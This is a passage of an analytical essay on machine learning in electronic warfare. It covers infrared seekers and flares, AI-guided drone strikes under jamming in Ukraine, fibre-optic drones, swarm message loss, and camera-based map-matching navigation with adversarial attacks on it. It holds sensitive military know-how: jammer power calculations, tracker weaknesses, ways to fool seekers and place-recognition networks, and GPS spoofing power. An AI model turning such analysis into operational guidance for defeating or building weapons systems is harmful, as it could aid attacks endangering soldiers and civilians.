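At close range, a learned seeker could use the details in an image to tell an aircraft from a flare. An aircraft has wings, a fuselage and a plume attached to its engine, while a flare is a compact hot spot that falls behind. At long range, little of this detail is visible. With pixels as fine as those in Zheng and colleagues' camera, a 15-metre fighter seen from the side spans about 7 pixels at 6 kilometres, and enlarging it to 64 pixels adds no detail. At 1 kilometre it spans about 44 pixels, but a missile closing at 600 metres a second then has less than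 two seconds left.

The reported errors fit this. Recognition was weakest when the missile came from the side, at 60 to 100 degrees to the aircraft's axis. The aircraft's shape was unclear in the first dozen frames. At short range, the aircraft's manoeuvres produced trails of flares that looked like an aircraft, which caused many false alarms.

*Anti-Interference Recognition* reports an overall recognition rate of 94.17 percent on 24,465 test images, about 3 points higher than an older statistical classifier. The rate is 23,589 recognised objects divided by the number of images plus 584 false alarms. However, according to the paper, the 23,589 include the false alarms, and removing them lowers the rate to 91.8 percent. The older classifier's rate may contain the same error, so the newer method could still be ahead after both rates are corrected.

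A more important limitation is that the tests use only simulated images, and the only decoys in them are flares that act as point sources. A decoy that spreads out to the size of an aircraft would remove much of the difference in shape, and a laser would hide the shape altogether. The researchers call for a larger set of examples and more features based on shape. A recogniser can also perform better on simulated images than on real ones. Westlake cites an earlier ship classifier that scored 87 percent on synthetic silhouettes and 70 percent on real images.

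### Learned recognition under infrared dazzle

The open literature seems to contain few direct measurements of how often a neural network recognises a target while a laser dazzles an infrared camera, although armed forces may have unpublished ones. The available studies each cover part of the question.

Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Gao and colleagues that compared the features a convolutional network computed from pictures before and after dazzling. The study used the change in features, together with the share of the target that the laser spot covered, to mark out the area that a laser can effectively dazzle. A large change in features makes an error likely, but it does not measure how many targets are missed.

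Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, made a network miss targets in infrared images by adding adversarial perturbations to the part of the image that contains the target. An expert could still recognise the targets that the detector missed. The perturbations were edits to stored images, and a laser cannot reproduce them because it only adds light, in a patch whose shape depends mostly on the seeker's lens.

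Stein and Stern tested a real visible-light laser against a real camera, but the stripes it produced depend on a rolling shutter. Many cooled infrared sensors expose the whole frame at once, so a short pulse would brighten the same spot and leave no stripes.

It is therefore an open question whether a learned seeker resists dazzling better than a template matcher. A network might recognise a ship from the bow sticking out of the saturated patch, where a template of the whole ship would match poorly. But it might also accept one of Lewis and colleagues' silhouettes more readily than a template matcher would, just as the more accurate lidar detectors accepted more phantom vehicles. Researchers could find out by running both on the same dazzled footage, with and without a target, and counting the misses and false detections at each laser power. Training on dazzled images would probably help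 against the lasers and patterns in those images, but it is less certain to help against others.

### Jammers that identify the seeker

Defenders can also use learning. A lamp or laser misleads a rotating-mask seeker only if it flashes in a suitable pattern, and an aircraft's crew seldom knows which type of missile is coming. Some of the light that enters a seeker reflects back out through the spinning mask, which modulates it in a way that reveals information about the seeker. A network trained on such reflections could identify the seeker type and choose the pattern, much as networks in radar identify jamming and choose a countermeasure.

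A network that identifies seekers by the rhythm their masks produce would be weak on unfamiliar types, and the wrong jamming pattern might do nothing while the beam keeps marking the aircraft. An imaging seeker has no mask and so produces no such rhythm. Against such a seeker, a network would be most useful for recognising that the rhythm is missing, so that the system switches to dazzling and releases flares.

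## Radio jamming and the switch to machine-vision guidance

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine had no guidance of their own early in the war. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears video goggles and steers it into the target by radio. Jammers disrupt the radio link, so both armies have started using onboard computers to steer the last stretch of the flight.

### Control and video

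An FPV drone has two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back. A jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, which is on the drone for control and at the pilot's ground station for video.

A jammer on the target therefore gains on the control link as the drone approaches. If both transmitters radiate equally in all directions with nothing in the way, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone is

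J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₚ) × (dₚ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₚ are the powers of the jammer and the pilot's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₚ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the pilot transmits 1 watt from 10 kilometres away and the jammer 10 watts. With the jammer 3 kilometres from the drone, the jamming is about 110 times (20 dB) stronger than the pilot's signal. At 300 metres it is about 11,000 times (40 dB) stronger. CSIS, the think tank, puts the reach of the portable jammers that protect valuable equipment at 200 to 300 metres.

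Control links are harder to jam than these numbers suggest because stick movements need very little data, so the transmitter can hop among many narrow channels. A jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them. With 100 channels, that cuts its power on each one by 20 dB. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes visiting a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026 and finding the control links remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. An opponent could in theory predict the hopping pattern and send false commands, but he thinks Russian units are much better at broadband noise jamming.

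Schwennesen describes video as the weaker link. Analogue video takes up a wide band at fairly high power, so it is easy to find and overpower. Because the receiver is with the pilot, the jammer doesn't have to be near the target, and Russian units jam from high ground well behind the front. The pilot's goggles fill with static, and the pilot can no longer see where the drone is going. Digital video is more robust, but it costs more and has a delay of about 100 milliseconds, compared with 20 for analogue. Schwennesen says analogue still dominates at the front for that reason. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes the shift to digital as further along. It adds that FPV drones have spread from two main control bands in 2023 to frequencies between 300 and 1,200 megahertz, more than the available jammers can cover.

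Both links can also fail without a jammer. Radio at these frequencies travels roughly in straight lines, and over smooth ground it reaches about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A pilot with a 5-metre mast loses contact with a drone 20 kilometres away once it descends below about 7 metres. Hills and buildings block the signal sooner, so a pilot often loses the picture in the final dive.

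### From the operator's mark to the impact

CSIS describes how pilots use VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. The pilot flies toward the target area while the screen shows signal strength and the signal-to-noise ratio. If that ratio drops to around zero, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed zone. Once the target appears in the picture, the pilot marks it and activates the lock, and the onboard computer starts the final descent. The pilot can still nudge the drone toward a weaker part of the vehicle until the link drops, after which the drone continues alone.

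The tracker must find the marked object again in each new image. In a common design, it stores the patch of pixels inside the operator's box, searches the area around the box in the next image for the best match, moves the box there and updates the stored patch. A flight program then steers the drone to bring the box to where it would appear on a collision course. The module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, also separates tracking from steering, and adds a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100.

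None of this requires a radio, because the tracker takes its images directly from the camera. Noise on the video link therefore doesn't reach it, but a laser shone into the lens does. The onboard computer also avoids the delay in the pilot's picture. CSIS gives signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. These delays are far longer than Schwennesen's figures.

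The tracker is most vulnerable when it updates its stored patch. If the box has slipped slightly, the new patch includes some of the background, and the next match may slip further. Designers can limit this by checking the patch against a separately trained vehicle detector.

### The case that autonomy defeats jamming

Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at the Ukrainian state defence technology cluster Brave1, said in a 2024 Reuters report carried by NDTV that soon "there will be no connection on the front line" between pilot and drone. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a drone that has locked onto its target can hit it "even after losing communication with the operator".

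Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot with the call sign Mex on a strike 20 kilometres away against what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* makes the most sweeping claim, that an AI drone, "in a certain sense", "cannot be confused by electronic warfare".

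The argument holds when the drone locks on from outside the jammer's range. If the jammer covers 300 metres around a tank and the drone locks on from 1 kilometre, the pilot's work is done before the drone reaches the jamming. CSIS concludes that localised jammers then lose much of their effect.

The hit rates that usually accompany the argument are officials' and manufacturers' claims.

| Source of the claim | Flown by hand | With AI guidance |
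|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | around 80%, a prediction |
| CSIS, summary of findings | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators, interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | no figure |

The first row comes from Reuters' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems* (2024), which does not name the official. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* attributes the same figures to Makarchuk, whose organisation promotes the technology. The 80 percent figure was a forecast, made when such drones were still rare.

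CSIS says AI guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges it gives work out to between 3.5 and 8 times. Compared with skilled pilots, the gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Those numbers follow from the hit rates (1 ÷ 0.12 is about 8, and 1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.3), so this may be the same claim in another form.

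It is also unclear what the 80 percent is a share of. A drone hits only if it reaches the area, the operator finds and locks the target, and the tracker holds the lock. If half the drones reach the area, 80 percent of those get a lock, and 80 percent of the locks end in a hit, the seller could truthfully advertise 80 percent. But only 32 percent of launches would end in a hit, which is no better than a decent pilot achieves.

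Jamming also makes the hit rate harder to measure. NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 guidance units by October 2024, but the company's Dmytro Vovchuk told Reuters that heavy jamming often prevented visual confirmation of strikes. He was certain of three destroyed tanks, "as well as a lot" of strikes on logistics targets.

A 2026 trial offers better evidence because every competitor faced the same task. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in at most three attempts, and six of seven manufacturers passed. A product with a true hit rate of p passes the test with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a 50 percent hit rate gives a 50 percent chance of passing, and a 70 percent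 hit rate gives a 78 percent chance. Six passes out of seven are therefore consistent with a hit rate near 80 percent or a noticeably lower one. The published scenario mentions no jamming, which would have mattered most in the minutes before the lock.

### What the two armies had fielded

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI and machine learning at scale. Russia's Lancet-3 had shown problems with its target lock. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The institute does not explain the swerve, but tracker drift of the kind described above could cause it.

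The institute also cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and said in May 2025 that it was still "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, the guidance had trouble with moving vehicles, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

CSIS, writing at about the same time, was more favourable about the technology but not about its spread. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions. The operator confirms the target, and the software then carries out that decision.

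The institute's finding no longer holds for longer-range drones. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The share of strikes using AI rests on that source alone. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that the precise role of the Hornet's AI is very difficult to know. For drones overall, Censor.NET reports the ministry's claim that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, but doesn't give the starting number.

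The Hornet's lock is useful even without enemy jamming, because its operator stays in contact through a Starlink satellite terminal and steep dives sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian analyst and former drone operator, explains this in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, a summary of Business Insider reporting. He says all the systems now in use still have a human in the loop to a considerable degree.

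That may not be true of Russia's. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said in December 2026 that Russia was sending AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports that, according to Lee, some of these drones operate fully autonomously. The recognition software produces many false positives, and Lee says nobody should use it without a person involved. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

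### What jamming still does

The lock solves the problem of the last few hundred metres, but jamming that starts earlier can keep the drone from getting a lock. The Institute for the Study of War cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, not near the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with a drone after launch. Cruise control can hold the drone's direction, but a drone that flies 5 degrees off for 2 kilometres ends up about 175 metres to one side, and the pilot then has to find the target again in whatever video still gets through. CSIS cites Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that friendly jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones too.

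The operator also chooses the target from the transmitted picture, which jamming degrades. Noise makes a tank, a decoy and a burnt-out hull look more alike, and the operator may put the mark slightly off the vehicle. The tracker, which works from clean images, then accurately follows the wrong patch. The noise also reaches the input of a model that searches for targets from the ground, as the ministry's Avengers software does with live video from drones. Moving recognition onto the drone removes this weakness because the detector works from the original images, but the operator who approves the result may still see a noisy picture.

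Operators who expect to lose the video feed have a reason to lock on early, while the target is still small in the image. On a typical wide-angle FPV camera, which covers 120 degrees with 720 pixels, a 7-metre tank seen from the side at 500 metres is about 3 pixels long. This is consistent with the manufacturer's complaint about FPV cameras. A camera that covers 30 degrees with 1,920 pixels would show the same tank as 25 pixels long at 1 kilometre. Differences between cameras may explain much of the gap between that complaint and CSIS's average recognition range of 1 kilometre.

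Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that he can set the mark 2 to 3 kilometres from a car and the software, which has learned what cars and motorcycles look like, will adjust to it. A rough mark is therefore good enough, but the software picks the exact object and could pick the wrong car if two are near the mark.

Once the link is lost, the operator can no longer correct such a mistake. A drone that locks at 1 kilometre and flies at 25 metres a second needs 40 seconds to reach the target. If the link fails at 300 metres, the operator has had 28 seconds to notice an error and steer away. If it fails at the moment of the lock, the operator cannot steer away even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. One expert in UNN's article raises the same worry about drones that fly 200 kilometres by themselves, since an error on the way could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

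### A cable instead of a radio

The alternative to machine vision is to replace both radio links with a hair-thin optical fibre that unwinds from a spool on the drone. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, and it emits no radio signal for a jammer to detect or drown out. Unlike machine vision, it lets the pilot keep a clear picture and full control until impact.

Molloy reports that a Ukrainian radio specialist first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and that Ukrainian units copied them within a week. One of her interviewees says his company had built one in 2022 but abandoned it because 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. By January 2026 both sides' drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports give ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and up to 65 for Russian drones. The drones can fly down stairwells and into basements, where a radio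 signal would fail at once.

A fibre-optic drone's spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less sharply. In woodland the fibre catches on branches. Russian pilots in Kursk had to slow down among the trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, discarded fibre covered the ground so thickly that it wound around vehicles' wheels and stopped them.

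Soldiers seem to have preferred fibre-optic cable to machine vision at short distances. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one branch of the forces, but it suggests that crews who can have a human pilot on an unjammable link prefer that to a tracker. The Hornet flies far beyond the length of any spool, so machine vision has no such competitor at that range. Cable and radio can also work together. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russia had introduced fibre-optic drones that relay radio signals to other drones, which extends their range to as much as 60 kilometres.

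### Swarms that lose their messages

A drone that has lost contact with its pilot may also have lost contact with nearby drones. This matters for swarms, in which drones divide targets among themselves. CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine had not gone beyond small-scale experiments, and Euromaidan Press also judges that the technology isn't ready.

Most research on learned cooperation takes place in simulation. Engineers train a team by reinforcement learning with a shared reward, and each member's policy receives its own observations and messages from the others. If a message fails to arrive and the software fills the gap with zeros, the policy may treat the zeros as a real report, such as a teammate at the origin of the map. A missing message could also mean either that the teammate is jammed or that it has been shot down.

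One way to make a team of agents less sensitive to communication errors is to delete whole messages at random during training, as Kim, Cho and Sung do in *Message-Dropout* (2019). Another is to train the team to need fewer messages. In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020), each agent keeps its teammates' recent messages and sends a new one of its own only when the content has changed enough to matter. In simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft II, teams trained this way coped with lost transmissions much better than teams trained with earlier methods.

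Jamming differs from random message loss. If each message has an independent, even chance of being lost, a drone misses ten in a row about once in a thousand times. Near a jammer, the drone and its neighbours miss all of them, a situation that is rare in the training of a policy that has only seen scattered gaps. Messages also go out of date quickly, because a teammate flying at 20 metres a second is 100 metres from its last reported position after 5 seconds. Messages that do get through may be wrong if someone is spoofing the swarm's satellite positions.

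If six drones each pick one of six targets at random, without contact, they hit only four different targets on average, even if nothing else goes wrong. A fixed rule agreed before launch, such as assigning the leftmost target to drone 1, needs no messages, but it fails if the drones' cameras don't cover the same targets. Russia appears to have found another way to coordinate drones without radio. The Institute for the Study of War describes a swarm of six drones, seen in May 2025, whose wings had different colours so that the drones could recognise one another by camera.

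## Navigation by matching camera images to maps

A drone that has lost its satellite fix can still work out its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Cruise missiles have done this since the 1980s without any learned component, and drones now do it with neural networks. Radio signals cannot change how the ground looks, but weather, seasons and war damage do, and an opponent could in principle do so deliberately.

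### Height profiles and black-and-white pictures

The American Tomahawk cruise missile flies on inertial navigation and corrects the growing error at chosen places along its route. One method is Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM). A radar altimeter measures the missile's clearance above the ground, and the computer subtracts this from the missile's altitude to get the height of the terrain. After recording a strip of heights, it compares the strip with every strip of the same length in a stored grid by computing

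m = Σ |rᵢ − yᵢ|

where rᵢ is a measured height and yᵢ the stored one. The strip with the smallest m gives the position.

The missile's altitude reading may be wrong by a constant amount, so the computer subtracts the average from each set of heights before comparing them. In an invented example, the missile measures heights of 42, 55, 48 and 63 metres, which become −10, 3, −4 and 11. A stored strip of 143, 154, 149 and 162 metres becomes −9, 2, −3 and 10. The sum of the absolute differences, m, is only 4, although the averages are 100 metres apart. For a stored strip of 150, 150, 160 and 148 metres, m is 40.

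Cannon and Carl (1974), in *TERCOM Performance*, simulated the system for the US Air Force with a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each 400 feet (122 metres) wide. A strip of 48 cells could start at 1,088 places in the grid. The design they examined subtracted the average of the whole grid from the stored heights. A strip in a valley therefore never matched its own stored copy exactly, and some fixes were wrong no matter how small the measurement noise was. Subtracting each stored strip's own average raised the success rate to 100 percent at low noise on artificial terrain. Results were worse on real terrain, which Cannon and Carl linked to the amount of flat ground, where one strip looks much like another. They found that the manufacturer's model explained only about 38 percent of the variation in flight-test results.

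*Terrain-aided navigation of an unpowered tactical missile using autopilot-grade sensors* applies a related method to a glide bomb. A Kalman filter uses frequent altimeter readings and the slope of the stored terrain to correct the position almost continuously, without waiting for a whole strip of readings.

Tomahawk's most precise corrections come from a camera and the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC). Carr and Sobek (1980) described the concept in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)* before it entered service. Irani and Christ explain how it scores a match in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*. Software reduces the camera picture's resolution, subtracts the local average brightness and turns every pixel black or white according to the sign of the result. This removes most differences in lighting and contrast between the camera picture and the reconnaissance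 image used to make the map. The software then lays the picture over the map at every possible position and counts the pixels that agree.

Unrelated pictures agree in about half their pixels by chance, so a wrong position can occasionally match better than the right one. For a picture with 1,000 independent pixels, chance agreement averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If shadows and changes on the ground have cut the agreement at the true position to 55 percent, and the map has 10,000 possible positions, about eight wrong ones will match at least as well.

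Tomahawk therefore takes several pictures. The older Block II version finds the best position for each of three successive pictures and accepts a fix only if at least two of them are consistent with the missile's own motion. Block IIA shifts each picture's scores to allow for the motion and adds them up. In the example, combining four pictures halves the standard deviation, so a wrong position almost never reaches 55 percent. The actual margin is smaller because neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike.

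### Matching with learned descriptors

Visual place recognition replaces the pixel count with a learned comparison. A neural network turns an image into a descriptor, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Before the flight, software computes a descriptor for every tile of the satellite imagery. In flight, the network computes one for the camera frame, and the software finds the tile at the smallest distance

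D = √Σ(qᵢ − tᵢ)²

where q is the frame's descriptor and t the tile's. Designers typically train the network on triplets, consisting of an image, another image of the same place and an image of a different place. The training penalty is

max(0, D(same place) − D(different place) + margin)

so it disappears once the different place is farther away than the same place by the chosen margin. If the training pairs show places in different seasons and light, the network learns to give them similar descriptors anyway. A military designer may have satellite images of enemy territory but little drone footage to pair with them. *Beyond Paired Data* (2025) addresses that problem by training a drone's localisation network on the reference imagery alone.

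The closest tile gives only a coarse position. With one tile every 100 metres, the estimate can be 70 metres off even when the match is correct, so the system may then compare the frame with the tile in more detail. The descriptors need little storage: a corridor 200 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide needs 80,000 of them, or about 160 megabytes if each has 512 four-byte numbers.

The navigation filter handles each match as it would a satellite fix, so small errors in successive matches largely average out.

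The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, a study of substitutes for satellite navigation, says that modern place recognition uses the same fundamental algorithm as Tomahawk. That is a fair description of the search, but the scores differ. An engineer can estimate how often unrelated black-and-white pictures will agree by chance, but no comparable formula exists for how often a network will give two different places nearly the same descriptor, so the designer has to test it on similar ground.

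### Visual odometry and the area to search

Visual odometry uses a camera but no map. Software tracks points on the ground from one frame to the next and converts their shift into distance, using the drone's height. If a point moves 100 pixels and each pixel covers half a metre, the drone has flown 50 metres. Each step adds a small error, so the total error grows with distance. An error of 1 percent puts the estimate off by 2 kilometres after 200 kilometres. A constant heading error of one degree would put the drone 3.5 kilometres to one side after the same distance.

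Map-matching error does not grow with distance travelled, so a correct match at the 200th kilometre is as accurate as one at the first. But the system may go long stretches without a match, and if it searched its whole map every time, it would find many places that resemble the camera image. Odometry and inertial navigation keep the position estimate updated between matches and limit the search to the area around that estimate.

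This arrangement fails if the drift exceeds the search radius. Suppose the software searches within 500 metres of the estimate, which covers about 79 tiles at 100-metre spacing. With 1 percent drift and a match every 10 kilometres, the estimate is about 100 metres off when the next search begins. After 60 kilometres without a match, it may be 600 metres off, and the search no longer includes the right tile. The software still returns the wrong tile that matches best. If the filter accepts it, the next search starts from a false position. Cannon and Carl assumed that every strip began inside the stored grid and did not study what happened otherwise.

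A designer can let the search area grow with the filter's uncertainty, but a radius of 2 kilometres takes in about 1,260 tiles, 16 times as many as a radius of 500 metres. The software should therefore require a better match, or several consistent ones, before it accepts a position. Tomahawk's planners avoid much of the problem by ordering corrections from coarse to fine, with TERCOM or GPS before the camera.

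### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in June 2026 that Russian units can jam or spoof navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). A neural network on Ukraine's mid-range strike drones therefore processes camera images continuously to help them hold course. The ministry describes both "correlating visual landmarks" with stored satellite data and calculating the drone's trajectory, which suggests a combination of map matching and odometry.

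Accounts differ on when the onboard systems take over navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, citing the ministry, reports that they do so once an operator has flown the drone to a designated target grid. *Middle-strike operations* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the FP-2, Hornet and Bulava as important drones of this class, with ranges of about 30 to 200 kilometres, and mentions autonomy only for the final kilometres. None of these accounts gives a position error or a failure rate for the matching. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes* (2026) relays a claim that Ukraine has quadrupled its destruction of equipment and supply routes at this depth, but that could be due to more drones as much as better navigation. The newsletter Trench Art reports that the best medium-range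 drones of Ukraine's special forces carry terrain matching with a downward camera as a backup.

The director of the Ukrainian manufacturer Perun said on television that its optical navigation calculates coordinates with an error of up to 5 percent, according to razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed*. The article doesn't specify what the 5 percent refers to. If it is distance flown, the error could reach 500 metres after 10 kilometres and 10 kilometres after 200. That would be accurate enough for reconnaissance near the front, but not for a long-range strike without map matches.

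Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* describes a module from the American company Vermeer with day and night cameras, inertial navigation and a disk that stores 3D terrain maps made from satellite imagery. RBC-Ukraine reports that the Ukrainian Ruta missile drone will get a combat-tested DSMAC-type system from Spain's UAV Navigation. Neither report gives an independent accuracy figure.

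The evidence for Russian map matching comes largely from wreckage. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* carries a statement by Ukrainian military intelligence, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026) dates to 5 October. The new version of this jet-powered drone has a system called Susanin, which compares optical sensor images with reference images in the computer's memory from launch to target. A magnetometer reduces gyroscope drift, which should limit heading errors like the one-degree error above.

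A larger relative, the Geran-5 K5-K, landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field. UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* reports that intelligence officers found Susanin on it too, running on a Chinese equivalent of the cheap Raspberry Pi computer. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* adds that a dual-band camera feeds the system and that the drone also carries a 16-element antenna against jamming. The recovered hardware is good evidence that Russia installs image matching, but not of how well the matching works. The intelligence agency calls Susanin a correlation system and mentions no neural network, so it may be closer to DSMAC than to learned place recognition.

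Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, says Russia had already used camera-based map matching on the Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones, according to UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*. He considers ordinary Google satellite images good enough for a basic version and expects Russia to use the method more widely in 2027.

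### Weather, old maps and ground that repeats

Clouds block a camera's view of the ground, and a drone that flies below them comes within reach of more guns. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* reports that the Geran-5's image matching is less accurate than satellite navigation, and noticeably worse at night without extra light or special processing. The Tomahawk missile lights the ground with a strobe at night. A thermal camera works in the dark, but the software then has to match a thermal image to a satellite image taken in daylight.

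The ground also changes after the satellite has photographed it. Shadows move during the day and disappear under overcast, leaves fall, and snow can cover roads and field boundaries. Near the front, shelling destroys buildings and woods that the map still shows. Tomahawk's planners forecast when each scene will match reliably, periodically compare new reconnaissance images with the old ones, and make a new map if too much has changed. A crew that loads public satellite images into a cheap drone is unlikely to take these steps. The planners' forecasts also had errors. At one site, Irani and Christ found that distortions in the picture's geometry reduced agreement by 8 percentage points on average, when the forecast was 2.

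Over open sea there are no landmarks for the camera to match, and odometry has only moving waves to track, so the drone must rely on inertial navigation alone. At 450 kilometres an hour, a 100-kilometre crossing takes 800 seconds, during which an accelerometer bias of one thousandth of g adds about 3 kilometres of position error. When the drone reaches the coast, the software has to search at least that far around its estimated position.

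Smoke, cloud and water usually weaken all the matches, so the drone can detect the problem with a threshold on match quality and fall back on its other sensors. Repeated patterns, such as orchards, forestry blocks and rows of identical houses, are more dangerous because the wrong place may match well.

Comparing several pictures helps less against errors caused by repeating patterns than against random errors. If an orchard's rows repeat every 10 metres, a match that is one row off in the first picture can be one row off in the next, so the positions stay consistent with the drone's motion. A 10-metre error matters little, but mistaking one housing estate for a similar one a kilometre away could take the drone well off course. The error persists until the drone passes something that occurs only once, such as a river bend.

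### Attacks on learned place recognition

Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, measured how deliberate changes to the input, all made digitally, affect several learned systems. Their data came from a ground robot in an office and on a campus, and from a car in Oxford.

In the robot tests, part of the descriptor was altered after the network had computed it. Replacing 40 percent of its numbers with random or constant values had little effect, because random values in such a long list seldom bring it closer to any particular wrong place. Using numbers copied from the descriptor of another place on the map did much more harm, especially in the office, where corridors already looked alike. When the types of attack were mixed, errors rose sharply once between 40 and 50 percent of the descriptor was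 changed. An attacker who can write to the drone's memory in flight would have simpler ways to attack it, so these tests mainly show which kind of change the matching tolerates.

The Oxford test changed the images themselves, using the fast gradient sign method:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here the loss grows as the match gets worse, and ε limits the change to each pixel. Malone and colleagues computed the changes for one network, MixVPR, and fed the same altered images to three others. In the table, a match is correct if it lies within 3 metres of the true position.

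| Network | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images | Mean error, original | Mean error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (attacked directly) | 86.2% | 24.5% | 2.9 m | 353.5 m |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |

The attack did far less damage to networks it was not computed for, and SALAD's mean error hardly changed. Even for MixVPR, the median error was only 8 metres, so most of the 353.5-metre mean must come from a minority of matches that were wrong by hundreds of metres or more. A navigation filter with low uncertainty in its predicted position would reject those matches. The test scored each image separately, without a filter, and the attack used the car's true position to do as much harm as possible. Against a drone with a working filter, the same changes might cause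 missing fixes more often than false ones. An attacker who aimed for errors just small enough for the filter to accept might do better, but Malone and colleagues did not test that.

They also simulated a detector that flags attacked images so that the robot can ignore them and change its speed to avoid further attacks. With 75 percent of attacks detected and false alarms on 25 percent of clean images, the mean error typically fell by about half. The largest errors stayed the same, at about 35 metres in the office and 81 metres on the campus. The simulated detector flagged images at random at these rates, so the result shows how good a real detector would need to be but doesn't show that one exists.

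Physical attacks on camera navigation are possible in at least one setting. Malone and colleagues cite earlier work in which a highly textured patch, which an attacker can apply digitally or place in the scene, made ORB-SLAM falsely detect that a robot had returned to a place it had already visited, which distorted the robot's map. The attack required no access to the software. ORB-SLAM recognises places with hand-designed image features, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

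### Repainting the ground or transmitting a signal

A camera that sees 200 by 200 metres of ground covers 4 hectares per frame. If an attacker had to alter about half of that ground to change the match, a rough assumption made by analogy with Malone and colleagues' descriptor tests, one false fix would require altering 2 hectares. Leading a drone along a false track for 10 kilometres would require altering about 1 square kilometre, and the altered ground would have to resemble another stretch of the map in the right order. A network may depend heavily on a few road junctions or a river, and changing those could then have more effect than their area suggests.

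Spoofing GPS by radio takes far less work than rebuilding a landscape to mislead map matching. By the free-space formula used for jammers, a transmitter radiating less than a tenth of a milliwatt matches the strength of the civilian GPS signal at a receiver 10 kilometres away in open view. It can affect many receivers at once, and the operator can change the false position in software. Encrypted signals and nulling antennas make spoofing harder, but it still takes less work.

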